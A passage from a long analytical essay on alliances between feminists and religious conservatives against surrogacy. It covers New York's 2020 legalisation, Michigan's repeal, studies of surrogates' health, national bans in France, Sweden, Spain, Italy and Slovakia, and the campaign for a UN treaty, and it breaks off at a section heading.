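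The opponents whose votes counted were Democrats in the legislature. Deborah Glick, who became its first openly gay member in 1991, called surrogacy "pregnancy for a fee" and said it was for the extremely wealthy. Liz Krueger, one of the most left-wing senators, had struggled with infertility but still objected to buying eggs and renting wombs. Cuomo said he did not understand Glick's reasoning. In *Unlikely Ally*, Desmond's interview for the National Catholic Register, Lahl said that Cuomo had called the bill's opponents homophobic. The charge did not fit Glick, or Steinem, a longtime supporter of gay rights.

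After a hearing on May 29, the sponsors added a Surrogates' Bill of Rights (Hoylman-Sigal 2019, *Hoylman, Paulin 'Surrogate Bill of Rights' to be Voted on in Senate*). The Senate passed the amended bill 40 to 21 on June 11. But on June 19 the Assembly's Speaker, Carl Heastie, said his members were not ready. He said the decision had depended on the Assembly's Democratic women, a handful of whom still had doubts.

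Lahl, who had helped organise the opponents, counted this as a victory for the coalition. Heastie's explanation suggests that the feminists mattered more than the Church, since the same Assembly had passed the abortion law that January despite the bishops' fierce opposition. The Catholic Conference could supply letters and Republican votes, but not a reason for a pro-choice Democrat to hold up a bill that gay-rights groups wanted.

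### New York, 2020

The doubters then offered their own bill, sponsored by Krueger and Assembly member Didi Barrett, to legalise surrogacy on stricter terms. It would have required intended parents to have lived in New York for a year, and would have left parentage unsettled for eight days after the birth. The eight-day window would have given the surrogate something like the protection a birth mother has in adoption, which the judges in the Baby M case had thought Whitehead deserved.

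Opponents had defeated the Child-Parent Security Act once, and Cuomo avoided a second separate vote by putting it into the state budget. The legislature passed the budget on April 2, 2020, as the first wave of Covid-19 was filling New York's hospitals, and the governor signed it the next day. An Assembly member who objected to surrogacy would have had to vote against that part of the budget during the emergency. Kalantry and White, in *New York State modernises its surrogacy laws*, describe the resistance as an alliance of radical feminists and religious groups against gay-rights and fertility organisations.

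The opponents had nevertheless changed New York's law. Gay City News' *New York State Legalizes Gestational Surrogacy* reports that the final version requires at least one intended parent to have lived in the state for six months. A surrogate has the right to a lawyer of her own choice and to comprehensive medical coverage. She also decides whether to end the pregnancy, so the law protects her whether she wants an abortion or refuses one. This addressed a concern on both sides of the abortion dispute. Lahl had described Californian women carrying triplets who refused to abort one of them and faced claims for breach of contract.

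These concessions addressed Steinem's complaints about safeguards much better than her objection to the fee. The surrogate has no right to change her mind after the birth. The Act, which took effect in February 2021, covers only gestational surrogacy, so a New Yorker still cannot be paid to bear her own genetic child for someone else, as Whitehead agreed to do.

### Michigan repeals its ban

After New York's vote, Romper's *New York Legalizes Paid Surrogacy, Ending a Decades-Long Ban* listed Arizona and Michigan as the two states that still had bans. Michigan's 1988 law voided even unpaid contracts, which did a great deal to discredit it. In January 2021 an unpaid surrogate gave birth to twins for Tammy and Jordan Myers of Grand Rapids, because breast cancer treatment had left Tammy unable to carry a pregnancy. Although the embryos came from their own eggs and sperm, judges refused to declare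 the couple the legal parents, and it took them nearly two years to adopt the twins.

In 2022 Michigan Democrats won both chambers of the legislature and kept the governorship, which gave them full control of the state government for the first time in almost forty years. Representative Samantha Steckloff, who had also had breast cancer, led the effort to replace the 1988 law. The Michigan Catholic Conference and Right to Life of Michigan opposed the bills, but no feminist campaign like the one in New York is known to have formed. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the repeal on April 1, 2024, and it took effect a year later. A surrogate in Michigan must now be at least 21, have given birth before and have her own lawyer, paid for by the intended parents.

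Other state legislatures made similar changes without having to repeal a well-known ban. Washington adopted rules for paid surrogacy in 2018, Colorado in 2021 and Massachusetts in 2024.

### How surrogates fare

The alliance said that surrogacy exploits poor women and endangers their health. The claim of exploitation has found little support in evidence from the United States. Scott, drawing on a 2005 review by the psychologists Janice Ciccarelli and Linda Beckman and on press reports, found that most surrogates have less money than the intended parents but few are poor, and very few regret being surrogates. Many use the fee for ordinary family expenses while staying at home with their children. Some are wives of soldiers serving abroad.

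In Britain, where surrogates may receive only expenses, Jadva and colleagues (2003) interviewed 34 surrogates about a year after the birth. About a third had found the first weeks after handing over the child difficult, but only two still reported any difficulty when interviewed. Söderström-Anttila and colleagues (2016) reviewed 55 studies of surrogacy and found little sign of serious psychological harm to surrogates, but warned that most of the studies had serious weaknesses. The samples were small, and unhappy surrogates may be less willing to talk to researchers.

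Surrogates' motives are harder to establish. The British women mostly said that they wanted to help a childless couple, and American studies report the same, whereas The American Interest asserts that nearly every surrogate gives money as her main reason. A woman can have both motives. The Pro-Choice Alliance for Responsible Research, which had campaigned on egg retrieval in California, was more careful. It called surrogacy a "class issue" because few women carry children for people poorer than themselves, and Scott's evidence supports this. But most paid work involves unequal wealth, so inequality does not by itself show that surrogates are exploited. The American and British findings do not apply to poor women in India, where conditions were much worse and some clinics kept surrogates in dormitories away from their own children.

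The medical claim has held up better. Woo, Hindoyan, Landay and colleagues (2017) compared surrogate and natural pregnancies in the same 124 American women, which removes many differences between surrogates and other mothers. They found that 10.7 percent of the single babies the women carried for others were premature, against 3.1 percent of the babies they had conceived naturally. The women also had more diabetes and high blood pressure when carrying for others.

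The largest study came from Ontario in September 2024, after Michigan had repealed its ban. *Severe Maternal and Neonatal Morbidity Among Gestational Carriers* (Velez, Ivanova, Shellenberger and colleagues, 2024) used health records for 863,017 births of single babies between 2012 and 2021. Of the mothers, 806 were gestational surrogates. Severe complications, such as dangerous bleeding, severe pre-eclampsia (a disorder involving high blood pressure) and admission to intensive care, affected 2.3 percent of women who had conceived without help, 4.3 percent of women who had used IVF for themselves and 7.8 percent of surrogates.

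Among other differences, the surrogates were more likely than the other women to live in poorer areas and to be obese. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that a surrogate's risk was about 3.3 times that of a woman who conceived without help and 1.9 times that of an IVF patient. Severe illness was not clearly more common among the surrogates' babies. The study included few surrogates, and health records may omit things that matter. But surrogates are supposed to be healthy women who have had uncomplicated pregnancies, so one would expect their risk to be lower.

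Nobody knows exactly why it is higher. The body may respond differently to an embryo with no genetic link to the woman carrying it, since women who become pregnant with donor eggs also have more pre-eclampsia. The same Ontario group reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that surrogates were about 40 percent more likely than women who conceived without fertility treatment to develop a new mental illness during or after pregnancy. This finding is a reason to doubt the reassuring interviews, or at least to follow surrogates for longer.

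Lahl had published a study with Fell, Bassett and colleagues in 2022. The 96 American women surveyed reported more high-risk pregnancies when carrying for others than when carrying their own children. The study's medical findings point the same way as the Ontario results, but it was easy to dismiss because the sample was small and Lahl wanted surrogacy banned.

These figures support the abolitionists' position more than Steinem's. Paying a surrogate is a crime in Canada, so the higher risk in Ontario arose under a law that allows only the unpaid surrogacy she accepted. But the figures do not settle whether surrogacy should be banned. Over ninety percent of the surrogates had no severe complication, and the law lets women take comparable risks in other ways, such as by becoming pregnant at an older age. The findings do show that a surrogate who is told only about the ordinary risks of pregnancy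 has not given informed consent. None of the legislatures that debated surrogacy between 2004 and early 2024 had this evidence.

### Gay parents and the left

Gay men were not prominent in the surrogacy debates of the 1980s. By 2014 Lahl thought that the legalisation of same-sex marriage was driving new surrogacy bills, and one father had told the *New York Times* that "surrogacy equality" should come next. A gay man who wants a genetic child needs a woman to carry the pregnancy, so a ban on paid surrogacy affects gay male couples more than most other couples, even if legislators wrote it with only infertile wives in mind.

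Feminist opponents answered consistently that they would refuse the same contract to a heterosexual couple. Sloan and Steinem both supported same-sex marriage, but their religious allies did not. When a Catholic lobbyist and a NOW board member testified against the same bill, a gay legislator had good reason to suspect that one of them did not want him to be a parent. Cuomo's accusation was unfair to the feminists, but their alliance with religious conservatives probably made it effective.

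Abortion politics also made surrogacy harder to oppose, because its supporters relied on the argument from women's choice, which had divided feminists since the Baby M case. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Debate Over Commercial Surrogacy Is Dividing Champions of the Sexual Revolution*, by a Catholic opponent of surrogacy, describes the disagreement among liberal feminists in New York as a growing fault line. Opponents could reply that an abortion involves no buyer, but Democrats who had just voted for an abortion bill in the name of women's choice did not want to explain that distinction before voting against a surrogacy bill.

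### IVF and the right

The right was also divided. Lahl expected help from anti-abortion organisations and got little. When she supported a 2014 Kansas bill to prohibit surrogacy, mainline Protestant and evangelical groups did much to defeat it, and some witnesses called the Virgin Mary the original surrogate. A Christian fertility doctor told legislators that he had studied the matter with the bill in one hand and his Bible in the other. Lahl told the National Catholic Register that far too many pro-life people had accepted such methods, and blamed "poor theology".

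Religious conservatives disagreed mostly about IVF, which many Protestants, unlike the Catholic Church, accept as a way for married couples to have children. Someone who accepts IVF and thinks of the embryo as the couple's own child may see a gestational surrogate as a generous helper, and may even welcome surrogacy as a way to bring a frozen embryo to birth.

Abortion opponents who rejected IVF had reasons to be wary of the alliance. Steinem opposed surrogacy on the same principle she used to defend abortion, women's control of their bodies. The Stop Surrogacy Now statement did not mention that clinics discard embryos, which many abortion opponents consider the greatest wrong in surrogacy. They could support the text, but only by leaving out their main objection. Rachel Lu, a conservative Catholic, did so willingly in The Week's *Against commercial surrogacy*, where she agreed with Steinem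 without claiming to share her other views.

The conservative movement also included gay parents by the 2020s. Dave Rubin, a conservative talk-show host, announced in 2022 that he and his husband were expecting two children through surrogates, and other conservatives argued in public about whether to congratulate him. Scott Bessent, who became President Trump's Treasury Secretary in 2025, has two children with his husband through surrogacy. Pronatalists, who want people to have more children because birth rates are falling, are divided over surrogacy too. Religious pronatalists tend to want earlier marriage and larger families, while those from the technology industry, such as Elon Musk, welcome almost any method of having children. Musk has had a child through a surrogate.

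In 2024 few Republicans were willing to restrict fertility treatment. In February Alabama's Supreme Court held that frozen embryos count as children under the state's law on wrongful death, and several clinics stopped offering IVF. Alabama bans nearly all abortions, but its Republican legislature gave the clinics legal immunity within three weeks. That summer the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, passed a resolution critical of IVF, while Donald Trump promised voters that the government or their insurers would pay for it. In February 2025, as president, he ordered his advisers to propose ways to make IVF cheaper and easier to obtain. Gestational surrogacy depends on IVF and the same clinics, so a conservative who wanted to ban it would now have to explain to Republican voters why an embryo transfer should be legal for a wife but not for a woman carrying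 a child for her.

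## National campaigns against surrogacy in Europe, 2014–2025

Most American legislators who took up surrogacy after 2004 were deciding how to treat a business that already operated in their states. In France, Spain, Italy and Sweden, the law already impeded surrogacy, so opponents mainly had to prevent legal change. Couples tested these laws by hiring surrogates abroad and then asking officials at home to register them as the child's parents.

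In *Mennesson v. France* (June 2014), the European Court of Human Rights made it harder for governments to refuse to recognise the legal parentage of children born through surrogacy abroad. Sylvie and Dominique Mennesson, a French couple, had twin daughters through a Californian surrogate in 2000, and French courts refused to recognise the girls' American birth certificates. The European court left France free to ban surrogacy, but held that France had violated the girls' right to respect for their private life by refusing to recognise their biological father as their legal father.

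### France: two movements a few metres apart

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled against surrogacy in 1991, holding that nobody may dispose of the human body or a person's legal status by contract. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, legislators later wrote the ban into the Civil Code and added criminal penalties.

The best-known opponent on the left in France was the philosopher Sylviane Agacinski, who is married to Lionel Jospin, a former Socialist prime minister. Like Carole Pateman, she argues that anyone who buys a pregnancy acquires the use of a person. On the right, the main opponent was La Manif pour tous, whose protests against same-sex marriage drew hundreds of thousands of people in 2012 and 2013. It also opposed IVF for lesbian couples, which most French feminists supported.

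The two sides acted at the same time but separately. In June 2015 the Cour de cassation was about to decide how to apply the European ruling. Frison-Roche's *Le Droit à l'Épreuve des contrats de maternité de substitution (GPA)* (2015) lists a statement that she, Agacinski, the Green politician José Bové and the philosopher Michel Onfray issued on June 16, and another that the conservative Alain Juppé issued alone the next day. In July the court told registrars to accept foreign birth certificates that named the biological father.

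On February 2, 2016, feminist and lesbian associations held a meeting inside the Assemblée nationale, chaired by the Socialist deputy Laurence Dumont. The Tablet's *Left-wing feminists call for global ban on surrogacy* (2016) reports that about 300 people, nearly all of them women, met to sign a charter against surrogacy. Three former ministers from Socialist-led governments took part. The organisers were abolitionists who wanted a ban across Europe, according to Alliance VITA's *National Assembly the court hearing for abolishing surrogacy* (2016), an approving account by an anti-abortion group. Agacinski described their position as "humanist, feminist and social, and therefore left-wing".

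The Vatican's newspaper, *L'Osservatore Romano*, praised the meeting on its front page. The historian Lucetta Scaraffia wrote there that the left had dared for the first time to oppose the "progressive lobby" without fear of being linked to conservative groups. She evidently thought the feminists helped the cause more on their own.

Deputies on the right tried to bring the two sides together. In June 2016 the Assemblée nationale debated two of their bills (*Compte rendu intégral*, 2016). One would have added to the constitution the principle that the human body is not at anyone's disposal, and the other was meant to stop French people from using surrogates. In committee, one supporter presented the bills to "republicans of all sides" as a way to build on Dumont's meeting, and called surrogacy the commodification of women's bodies, according to the Assemblée nationale. Neither bill became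 law. Surrogacy was already illegal, so the governing Socialists could oppose it without voting for the opposition's bills.

When activists protested against a surrogacy fair in Paris in 2021, most feminist associations refused to join La Manif pour tous and stood a few metres away, according to the National Catholic Register's *How Extreme Progressivism Is Fostering Feminists’ Unlikely Alliances With Christians and Conservatives*. Ana Deram, who helps to lead an international feminist coalition against surrogacy, explained to the paper that feminists who campaign with Christians face harsh attacks from other feminists, who assume that they will end up opposing abortion too. She thought this assumption was usually false.

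Agacinski's distance from La Manif pour tous did not fully protect her from accusations of homophobia. In 2019 a university in Bordeaux cancelled her lecture after student groups made that accusation and threatened to disrupt the event. Her critics could cite her objections to IVF for lesbian couples as well as to surrogacy.

France kept its ban on surrogacy, but the rules for children born to surrogates abroad changed several times. In 2019 the Cour de cassation upheld the Mennesson girls' birth certificates in full, including the naming of Sylvie Mennesson as their mother, and it soon did the same for other families. Parliament reversed much of this in 2021, so a parent without a genetic link usually had to adopt. In November 2024 the court accepted that French judges may recognise a foreign judgment naming a parent with no genetic link to the child.

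In May 2026 Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister running for president, asked for a new debate on surrogacy. The equality minister, Aurore Bergé, responded with an article in the newspaper *Ouest-France* that fifteen politicians from left and right signed, among them the Socialist Laurence Rossignol and the conservatives Xavier Bertrand and Rachida Dati (Entrevue's *Une tribune transpartisane contre la GPA relance le débat bioéthique*). They wrote that the law must protect children already born through surrogacy, but that protecting them did not mean approving of how they were born. No campaigning organisation signed the article.

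Opponents of surrogacy also continued to give different reasons. In a single week of November 2026, Gènéthique, a news site started by the anti-abortion Jérôme Lejeune Foundation, carried two articles against surrogacy. *GPA : le Haut Conseil à l’Egalité s’oppose à la banalisation* (2026) welcomed a report on violence against migrant women in which France's equality council called surrogacy a form of human trafficking. In the other, the jurist Aude Mirkovic complained that the country's top administrative court wanted to treat as normal the case of a child whom two men had "ordered" from a surrogate. Dumont's guests would have shared only the first article's argument.

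### Sweden: the feminists win without the churches

Sweden never passed a law forbidding surrogacy outright, but its rules on fertility treatment had much the same effect, because clinics could provide IVF only to a woman who would raise the child herself. In 2013 a majority of the Swedish National Council on Medical Ethics, which advises the government, concluded in a report that unpaid surrogacy could be ethically acceptable. The government appointed an inquiry the same year to consider whether to permit it.

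The Swedish Women's Lobby, a federation of women's organisations, and other feminist groups campaigned against any change. Kajsa Ekis Ekman, a left-wing journalist who had signed the Stop Surrogacy Now statement, supplied many of their arguments. Her book *Being and Being Bought*, published in Swedish in 2010, treats surrogacy and prostitution as related trades. She argues that prostitution turns a woman's sexuality into a product supposedly separable from her, and that surrogacy does the same to her pregnancy. Like Janice Raymond, she also objects to unpaid surrogacy.

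This reasoning was familiar to Swedish legislators. In 1999, Sweden made it a crime to buy sex but not to sell it, on the theory that prostitution harms women even when they agree to it.

The inquiry, led by Eva Wendel Rosberg, reported in February 2016 and advised against both paid and unpaid surrogacy in Swedish health care, mainly because women might be pressured to volunteer, often by relatives, and because researchers knew too little about how the children fared. These reasons were cautious and practical, and better evidence could in principle overturn them. The government accepted the advice, and in 2018 parliament passed new rules on assisted reproduction that still left surrogacy out.

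The Christian Democrats also opposed surrogacy, but they were a small party in a secular country, and the campaign did not depend on them. The Left Party opposed it too, while the Liberals, the Centre Party and RFSL, the main gay-rights organisation, favoured regulated, unpaid surrogacy. No joint campaign between the feminists and religious groups is known, but Ekman was willing to work with Christians elsewhere. She told the National Catholic Register that she had spoken at many of their conferences, and she praised the nuns of a Spanish order who help trafficked women. She thought ad hoc alliances among feminist, religious, conservative and Marxist groups were possible.

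Even in Sweden, parents could get around the law by going abroad. In 2019 the Supreme Court recognised a Californian judgment that had made an intended mother the legal parent of a child born to a surrogate, ruling that refusal would have infringed the child's right to family life.

### Spain: opposition in rival parties

Spanish law has declared surrogacy contracts void since 1988, whether or not the surrogate is paid, and treats the woman who gives birth as the mother. But it does not punish people who go abroad for surrogacy. The dispute therefore centered on a 2010 administrative instruction that let consulates register a child if a foreign court had confirmed who the parents were.

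Abolitionist feminists were influential in and around Spain's Socialist Party. In 2015 a group that included the philosophers Amelia Valcárcel and Alicia Miyares published the manifesto *No somos vasijas* ("We are not vessels"), and the Socialists came out against surrogacy. Further to the left, the Feminist Party protested at a surrogacy fair in 2016 and compared renting a womb to sexual exploitation, according to Catholic News Agency's *In Europe, Catholics and feminists unite against surrogacy* (2017).

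The right was less united. Vox, a nationalist party, promised to prohibit surrogacy, but the larger People's Party was divided. The liberal party Ciudadanos proposed a bill in 2017 to allow unpaid surrogacy under strict conditions, but it never passed. The debate resumed in 2023, when the television presenter Ana Obregón, then 68, became the legal mother of a baby born in Florida and conceived with her dead son's sperm. The People's Party leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, said he was willing to discuss unpaid surrogacy, while Socialist ministers called the practice violence against women.

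Spain's Socialists and Vox both opposed surrogacy but never campaigned together. The Socialists put their measure into an abortion reform of February 2023, which classed surrogacy as a form of violence against women and banned agencies from advertising it. But the law also let 16- and 17-year-olds end a pregnancy without their parents' consent. The People's Party and Vox voted against it, though a separate bill on advertising might well have attracted some of their votes.

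Spain's courts were stricter than its consulates. In 2014 the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, refused to let two men register as the parents of twins born in California. In 2022 it wrote that a commercial contract treated the surrogate and the child as mere objects, though it let the intended mother adopt the boy. In December 2024 it refused to recognise a Texan judgment. In April 2025 the justice ministry told consulates to stop registering these children based on foreign judgments. A parent now has to prove a biological link in Spain or adopt. Spain tightened its rules under a left-wing government and a court that drew heavily on the human dignity argument, at a time when left and right were hardly discussing the subject.

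### Italy: a ban that follows citizens abroad

Italy banned surrogacy in 2004 in one clause of Law 40. Catholic politicians had shaped the law, which restricted IVF so tightly that many feminists campaigned for its partial repeal in a 2005 referendum. The bishops urged people not to vote, and the referendum failed because turnout was too low. Judges later struck down several of the restrictions but kept the ban on surrogacy. In 2017 the Constitutional Court said that surrogacy intolerably offends women's dignity. Feminists who had fought the rest of Law 40 could therefore defend its ban on surrogacy.

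Se Non Ora Quando, an Italian women's movement best known for its 2011 mass rally against Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi, held a conference against surrogacy in the Chamber of Deputies in March 2017. According to Catholic News Agency, the participants asked the United Nations to stop Europeans from travelling abroad to hire surrogates. ArciLesbica, a national lesbian association, also came out against surrogacy that year, which put it at odds with the main gay-rights organisations and some of its own local clubs. In 2023, five hundred figures on the left signed a petition condemning the practice.

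Giorgia Meloni's right-wing party, Brothers of Italy, had meanwhile proposed its own bill against surrogacy abroad. It passed the Chamber in July 2023, and the Senate gave final approval on October 16, 2024, by 84 votes to 58 (ANSA's *Senate gives final OK to bill against surrogacy* (2024)). The 2004 clause already punished anyone who carries out, organises or advertises surrogacy with three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. The new law adds one provision, which applies the clause to Italian citizens who commit the offence abroad (Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore's *Surrogacy as a universal crime*).

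Supporters called this a "universal crime", which is misleading. A state may prosecute anyone for a universal crime such as genocide, wherever it occurs, but Italy claims authority only over its own citizens. The law does not apply to surrogates and clinics in California unless they are Italian.

The governing parties defended the law in language that feminists had used for decades. Meloni called it a rule against the exploitation of women's bodies and children. Matteo Salvini, leader of the hard-right League, welcomed the end of a business "that exploits women for economic purposes", according to Brussels Signal's *Italy approves bill criminalising surrogate motherhood* (2024). Italy's largest anti-abortion group called the law a historic success and asked for an international ban.

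The parliamentary left, including members who disliked surrogacy, voted against the law. The left-wing newspaper il manifesto reported that opposition senators disagreed about surrogacy but agreed that the bill was a "legal disgrace". Opponents also argued that it was aimed at gay couples, who already could not adopt or obtain IVF in Italy (International IDEA's *Italy* (2024)). About 250 Italian couples use surrogacy each year, and 90 percent of them are heterosexual, according to The Washington Times (2024). The concern remains because a man and a woman can return home with a baby without revealing that they used a surrogate, while two men cannot. In 2023 the same government had also told Milan to stop registering both members of same-sex couples as parents.

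The bill put feminist opponents of surrogacy in an awkward position, because a government they distrusted was offering nearly what the 2017 conference had requested. Marina Terragni, a feminist journalist who had long campaigned against surrogacy, backed the bill. In January 2025 the presidents of the two chambers, both from the governing parties, appointed her national ombudsman for children. Other feminists could agree with her about surrogacy but still oppose prison sentences for parents, or doubt that the government cared much about women.

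Italy's ban on surrogacy abroad is hard to enforce. A prosecutor needs evidence from a clinic in a country where surrogacy is legal, and a conviction would punish a couple who are raising a small child. Colleagues of the lawyer Filomena Gallo at the Luca Coscioni Association, which campaigns for freedom in medical decisions, have offered to defend couples in court. An attorney quoted by il manifesto said that the Supreme Court had dismissed the few earlier cases against couples who had used surrogates in countries where surrogacy was legal. The new provision was meant to allow such prosecutions, but it took effect only in December 2024 and cannot apply to earlier arrangements. No conviction under it is known.

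In May 2025 Italy's Constitutional Court held that two women who conceive through IVF abroad may both register as mothers in Italy. The ruling did not extend to male couples who use a surrogate, and the partner who is not the biological father must still apply to adopt.

### Slovakia: a ban inside a package

Of the five countries, only Slovakia put a surrogacy ban in its constitution. The ban resulted from a bargain between parties that mostly wanted other things.

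In early 2025 the Slovak government of Robert Fico, a populist who had moved from the social democratic left to attacking "progressivism", proposed a constitutional amendment. It would recognise only two sexes, restrict adoption largely to married couples, give parents control over sex education and claim sovereignty in "cultural and ethical" matters. The amendment passed its first reading in April with 81 votes, but final adoption requires 90. The opposition Christian Democrats (KDH) had a rival draft that would ban surrogacy and human cloning and give health and education workers the right to refuse tasks on grounds of conscience.

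Fico needed KDH's votes, and on June 13 the party agreed to support the coalition's text if it included the surrogacy ban and a clause defining a child's parents as a woman and a man. Parliament added these provisions a few days later but rejected the conscience clause, according to *House*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR. The government, still unsure of its majority, then postponed the final vote until September.

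The amendment passed on September 26 with exactly 90 votes to seven, with two abstentions. *How an unlikely majority gave PM Fico a constitutional triumph* (Dlhopolec, 2025) describes how two opposition members changed their minds after promising the day before to vote against it. One of them, Marek Krajčí, said a theologian had told him God could use Fico to advance good. Only 99 of the 150 members took part, which suggests that most of the liberal opposition stayed away.

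Národná rada Slovenskej republiky's *Ústavný zákon, ktorým sa mení a dopĺňa Ústava Slovenskej republiky* (2025) addresses surrogacy in one sentence, which forbids any agreement to bear a child for someone else. The ban covers paid and unpaid surrogacy and sets no penalty. Parliament placed it in Article 15, which protects the right to life and describes human life as worthy of protection before birth. That placement seems natural to Catholic legislators, but for feminists who defend legal abortion, it ties their cause to a constitutional sentence they dislike.

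Feminist arguments played a small part. On the eve of the vote, a conservative institute invited Olivia Maurel, a feminist and atheist born through surrogacy who campaigns against it, to speak with politicians from several parties. Kolárik, who works for that institute, writes in *The Constitutional Hussar's Cut* that Reem Alsalem, the UN's special rapporteur on violence against women, praised the ban. Hlas, a social democratic party in the government, contributed the amendment's guarantee of equal pay for men and women. Kolárik credits this guarantee with broadening support within the coalition, but there is no sign that it won votes from the liberal left.

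A Slovak feminist who agreed with Agacinski would have had to accept the rest of the package, which denied legal recognition to transgender people, kept adoption from same-sex couples and gave Slovak authorities grounds to set aside European law on family matters. Amnesty International's *Slovakia* (2025) had warned in April about the clauses on sex and adoption, and about proposals on abortion care and sex education. The draft did not yet contain the surrogacy ban, so the ban could not have prompted the warning. The most contested parts of the package did not concern surrogacy. According to the government, the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, found that a ban on surrogacy does not conflict with European human rights standards.

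Supporting the package also damaged political alliances. The liberal parties Progressive Slovakia and Freedom and Solidarity froze cooperation with KDH and with the movement whose members had crossed over. A left-wing politician who voted for the amendment would have lost her allies over a clause that many of them might have tolerated on its own. Even some Christian Democrats objected. František Mikloško, a Catholic and long-serving KDH member, abstained and called the bishops' support for the amendment "a fatal mistake".

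KDH could reply that the package was the only way to get the ban, because the party was in opposition with few seats and Fico had no particular interest in surrogacy. But the package made the ban's future depend on what happens to the other clauses. In November 2025 the European Commission opened proceedings against Slovakia over the claim that its authorities may decide how far EU law applies. In May 2026 Fico was citing the amendment as a reason to refuse to register same-sex marriages performed abroad. Defenders of the surrogacy ban must now explain their views on these disputes too.

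The ban may also affect families who took no part in the campaigns. Lilla Garayová, a law professor interviewed in *Slovakia’s Constitutional Reforms, PIL and Beyond* (Pasqua, 2026), expects Slovak courts to refuse more often to recognise foreign decisions on parenthood. She warns that some children could lack a legal parent, an inheritance or a nationality. The French politicians who signed Bergé's article wanted to protect children born through surrogacy, but the Slovak text makes no provision for them.

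### The argument for regulation

Defenders of regulated surrogacy argue that when a country bans it, couples go abroad instead, to places where the surrogate may be poorer and the rules weaker, and the child's legal status is left uncertain. They say a European law could copy the safeguards that New York and Michigan adopted but allow no payment beyond expenses. Judges could check the intended parents before conception, and the child would have legal parents at birth. Ciudadanos proposed roughly this kind of scheme in Spain, and the Luca Coscioni Association has drafted one for Italy.

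Some defenders of surrogacy are feminists, including the French philosopher Élisabeth Badinter, who has for years defended it as a woman's choice. On this view, Agacinski is wrong to compare surrogacy with prostitution, because she assumes that no woman could want to be a surrogate. Attal presents his position more modestly, saying that French society is already debating surrogacy and that politicians should not avoid the debate.

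The argument that bans push surrogacy abroad is strong against people who object mainly to exploitation, since a ban in Italy does not protect poor women in other countries. It is weaker against Maud Bregeon, the French government's spokeswoman, who says that motherhood is an intimate choice which a woman should not put at someone else's service, with or without pay (Entrevue's *Le débat sur la GPA ravive les fractures dans le camp présidentiel*), because her objection would apply even to a well-run system.

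Britain's experience also casts doubt on the promise that regulating surrogacy at home would end the trade abroad. Britain has allowed unpaid surrogacy since the 1980s, but many British couples still go overseas, partly because few women volunteer. To keep its couples at home, a country may have to let them pay surrogates, which most European defenders of surrogacy say they don't want. Regulation also would not remove the medical risks that researchers found in Ontario.

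### Why the bans lasted

The opponents in these countries had an easier task than those in New York. People who want to keep a law need only prevent a majority for changing it, and separate groups can do this without coordinating. A Socialist and a Catholic who both vote no don't have to agree on a text. In France in 2016, cooperation failed over the attempt to write a new text. Ireland, by comparison, had no ban to defend, and in 2024 it passed a law permitting unpaid gestational surrogacy.

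Feminist opponents of surrogacy also had more power within the state than their American counterparts. In France, Spain and Sweden they had colleagues in ministries, official equality bodies and large left-wing parties, and in Sweden and France feminists of the same current had already persuaded parliament to punish buying sex. The left therefore had its own reasons to refuse surrogacy, and religious conservatives were not the public face of the ban. In Sweden, for example, gay couples who wanted the law changed faced opposition from the Swedish Women's Lobby rather than from the clergy.

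The lobby for change was also weaker in Europe than in the United States. American brokers, clinics, lawyers and grateful parents could testify about a legal business in the next state. In Europe most of that business was abroad, and anyone with enough money could use it without waiting for parliament. The possibility of going to California probably did more to preserve the French and Spanish bans than any alliance, because the most determined couples could go there instead of campaigning at home. When these couples returned with children, judges and registrars had to decide questions that parliaments had avoided.

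Keeping apart from religious conservatives made it harder to accuse feminists of homophobia, an accusation Cuomo had made in New York. The lesbian associations at Dumont's meeting were especially hard to accuse. But this separation worked only for defending an existing law. Going further, for example by punishing citizens who go abroad for surrogacy, requires a majority to pass new legislation. In Italy and Slovakia the right had that majority and wrote the legislation on its own terms.

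## The campaign for a worldwide surrogacy ban, 2023–2026

Italy could punish its own citizens for hiring surrogates abroad, but no European government could close a clinic in California or Georgia. Opponents of surrogacy therefore asked the United Nations for a treaty abolishing the practice everywhere. Two international campaigns called for such a treaty. The first was founded mostly by Christians, and the second was a coalition of feminist associations.

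### The Casablanca campaign and the feminist coalition

In March 2023, about 100 experts from 75 countries signed the Casablanca Declaration, according to *International conference calls for worldwide ban on surrogacy*, Cooke's article for the anti-abortion group Live Action. They asked governments to ban surrogacy, paid or unpaid, and to work for a treaty against it. The National Catholic Register describes most of the campaign's founders as committed Christians. Its spokeswoman, Olivia Maurel, who was born to an American surrogate in 1991, is the atheist feminist who later spoke to Slovak politicians.

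Pope Francis met Maurel and other members of the campaign in April 2024. She told him that she disagreed with 95 percent of what the Catholic Church teaches but would join him against surrogacy. She considers surrogacy a form of slavery, and she thinks people of any politics or religion can agree that nobody may sell a human body. Opponents cannot easily dismiss her as a voice of the Church, which makes her useful to the Casablanca campaign in the way Kathleen Sloan was to Jennifer Lahl.

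The campaign works openly with the Vatican and the Italian government. That April it held a conference at a Catholic university in Rome, with speakers including a Vatican diplomat and Eugenia Roccella, Italy's family minister. Roccella had led a women's liberation group and campaigned for legal abortion in the 1970s, before moving to the Catholic right. In June the Holy See's mission in Geneva held a meeting at the UN on abolishing surrogacy, and Catholic News Agency reported that Maurel spoke there too. The moderator, Vatican official Gabriella Gambino, claimed that "a strongly negative view of surrogacy" was emerging "even from different political, ethical and religious positions", according to Vatican News (2024).

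The feminist campaign is the International Coalition for the Abolition of Surrogate Motherhood (CIAMS). In 2022, CIAMS and the European Network of Migrant Women published an investigation of how the surrogacy industry uses migrant women. CIAMS and the Casablanca campaign separately sent evidence for Reem Alsalem's *The different manifestations of violence against women and girls* (2025), a report to the UN General Assembly. No joint statement by the two organisations is known.

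Ana Deram, the co-president of CIAMS, was speaking for herself and not for the coalition when she described how other feminists attack those who campaign with Christians. She explained that feminists who keep their distance from Christians consider the right to abortion as important as a ban on contracts over women's bodies. Deram says growing up in communist Romania made her averse to ideological sectarianism. She thinks the two sides could at least have a fruitful dialogue if they respected their philosophical differences.

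Maurel could accept the Vatican's help because she joined the campaign as an individual. CIAMS is a coalition of associations and has to keep its members together. It probably also had little to gain from a joint campaign, since UN officials were already willing to hear it under its own name.

### What Alsalem reported

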